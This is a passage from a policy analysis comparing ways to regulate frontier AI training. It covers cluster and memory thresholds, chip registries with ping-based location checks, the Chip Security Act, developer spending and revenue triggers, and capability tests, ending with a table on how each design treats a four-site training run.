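Chips can form one cluster even if different companies own them. The limit works out to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about 1/6,300 of the US order's. Each of the four sites has 2,500 times as many chips as the limit allows, so the treaty would cover all four without adding their chips together.

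The conditions on links and workloads matter for much smaller groups of chips. Two groups of ten H100s in different cities would count as one cluster if they trained the same model, however slow the connection. In its version of the ban on structuring, the draft treaty also forbids breaking up a cluster to get below the limit or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the limits on training. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered group could do small runs, but a banned one would be impractical. Several groups working together could finish much sooner. The limit therefore depends on the joint-workload condition, which is also the hardest to check. An inspector can count the chips in an office but can't easily tell which other chips share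 their workload.

A small group also needs enough fast memory on its chips to hold a complete copy of the model and the working data for training, unless it splits the model with other groups. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can stay below a speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman therefore recommends a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, with registration for any cluster above either limit.

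Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force a developer hiding a 10²⁵ FLOP run to operate about five times as many groups for the same model quality, and would raise the cost by roughly half. The run would still be possible, but officials would have more sites, purchases and employees to notice.

Rahman's argument that the burden on everyone else is minimal is already out of date. It relies on a standard server with eight H100s having only 640 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA also sells servers with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Five of these chips exceed the memory limit, and seven exceed the speed limit. A university department with one of these servers would have a covered cluster. Its government would have to list the chips in a register, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips. The department might have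 to keep its server in a larger data center and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way.

A limit this low is also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They consider it unclear whether officials could find 1,000 chips, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A lower limit therefore covers more split runs but makes violations harder to find. These drawbacks may be justified under a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, but they would be out of proportion in a law that only requires reports on the largest runs.

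### Chip registries and location checks

A registry can track chips instead of buildings, recording who has each chip and where it is. Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it uses, and Rahman expects distributed training to need more hardware for the same result. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track new chips from the factory through sale to installation, which is practical as long as only a few companies can make the chips.

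For the four-site run, the registry would show 160,000 H100s at four addresses. At 40% utilisation those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, ten times what the run needs, so officials would have good reason to ask the owner about its models. But the registry wouldn't show whether the sites had trained a model together, or trained anything at all. If the chips belonged to eight cloud companies, officials would also need rental records.

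An owner can also move chips without updating the registry. Ping-based location verification is one way to check. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area, but the method is better at showing that a chip has left a region than at identifying its building.

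Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of the method on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the options and finds pings the most robust and feasible, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a compute registry would need such a body too.

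Congress is considering a bill that would require such checks for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could do what the bill requires.

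The committee's text is fairly flexible. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pings are only one of several permitted methods, and that the alternative of "periodic" audits might give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The CAIS Action Fund, defending the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, says it can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

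By July the bill was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). It was not yet law in early December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). The bill is meant to catch smuggling, so even if it passes, it would not cover four sites in the United States running chips that never left the country.

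Officials could learn much more about training from a registry if each chip also counted its own operations. Ansari notes that H100s already have performance counters that track FLOP, but they were designed for debugging, and software can access them too easily for the counts to be trustworthy. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Officials would still have to work out which operations were used for which model.

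### Triggers based on the developer

A rule can avoid counting sites and chips by applying to developers above a certain size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest counting only spending on compute, or covering every developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

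Their main objection to model-based thresholds is that regulators have to keep deciding what counts as training and what counts as a new model. These questions came up earlier with two-stage runs, distilled student models and unreleased parent models. Regulators would not have to answer them under a spending rule. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running, however it divided the work into models.

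A developer might instead split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law can already deal with this. Banking law uses tests of common control, and labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they form an "integrated enterprise". Courts can also disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it. Because there are so few frontier developers, such a split would probably be obvious.

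They are less confident about developers that spend little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending rule would miss many of the companies making them, and they admit that they have no very good answer. The problem may also arise with large models. The four-site run uses about 138 million chip-hours, which would cost $280 million to rent at $2 per hour. A company that rented the chips and had few other expenses would be far below $1 billion, although its model would be trained with twenty times the EU's threshold for compute. If it bought the chips at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 each, it would spend $5 billion. The sample wording doesn't make clear whether buying hardware counts as spending on research.

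The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York use the previous year's revenue, and only add duties for companies that are already frontier developers because of a model's compute. California includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a company can't avoid the test by dividing its business among subsidiaries. But revenue is a poor measure of research. A new company that raised billions from investors and trained a very large model would have only the basic duties if it had nothing to sell.

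A threshold on a developer's total training compute would be closer to what regulators care about. The company in the opening section used a total of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year to train four models, including synthetic data and fine-tuning. Dividing that work among more models wouldn't change the total, and the compute used to train an unreleased parent model would count even if the company sold only its student. But the regulator would need rules for separating training from ordinary use, which is difficult for reinforcement learning.

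The rule would also need a carefully chosen counting period. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP per calendar year, a developer could start the 36-day run on 14 December, do half of it in each year, and stay within the limit in both. Counting compute over any 12 consecutive months would prevent this.

A related proposal would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was considering such an organisation. The proposal would still need to define "frontier developer".

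### Triggers based on what the model can do

If the aim is to find dangerous models, the most direct trigger for reporting is a test of what a model can do. A test of the finished model gives the same result whether the developer trained it at one site or twenty, and it can detect abilities that a student model learned from a parent model whose training compute was not counted.

The United States adopted a trigger of this kind on 2 June 2026, in the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order doesn't set a compute figure or define a cluster.

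The order also imposes no duty to report. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The framework may be less voluntary in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI policy from the advocacy group ARI, says that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

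A capability test comes late because it needs a trained model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the rules. The order partly avoids this because the government does the testing, but developers still choose whether to submit a model. A test of cyber skills also doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

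The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a broader definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier AI laws address.

### The four-site run under each design

The table assumes that one American company owns all four sites, except where it mentions renting. The first three rows use the 2023 order's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

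| Design | What it counts | Does it cover the four-site run? | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster rule based on links | Sites with fast enough links between them | Only if the links qualify | Sites that train together over slower links |
| Cluster rule based on joint workloads | Sites that train the same model | Yes, once the company plans the run | Capacity that nobody has yet decided how to use |
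| Cluster rule based on ownership | All of a company's chips | Yes | A run on chips rented from several small owners |
| Draft treaty | Any set of chips above 16 H100s | Yes, each site separately | Small groups whose joint work inspectors can't detect |
| Chip registry | Chips, wherever they are | It shows 160,000 chips but not the run | Unregistered chips, and what the registered ones are doing |
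| Research spending above $1 billion a year | The developer's budget | Unclear if the company bought the chips; no if it rented them and spent little else | Developers that spend less |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | The developer's sales | Only if the company already earns that much | Well-funded companies with little to sell |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training in any 12 months | All the developer's training | Yes | Training that the developer passes off as ordinary use |
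| 2026 US order | A model's cyber abilities | Only if the developer volunteers the model and it scores high enough | Models that nobody submits, and dangers other than cyberattacks |
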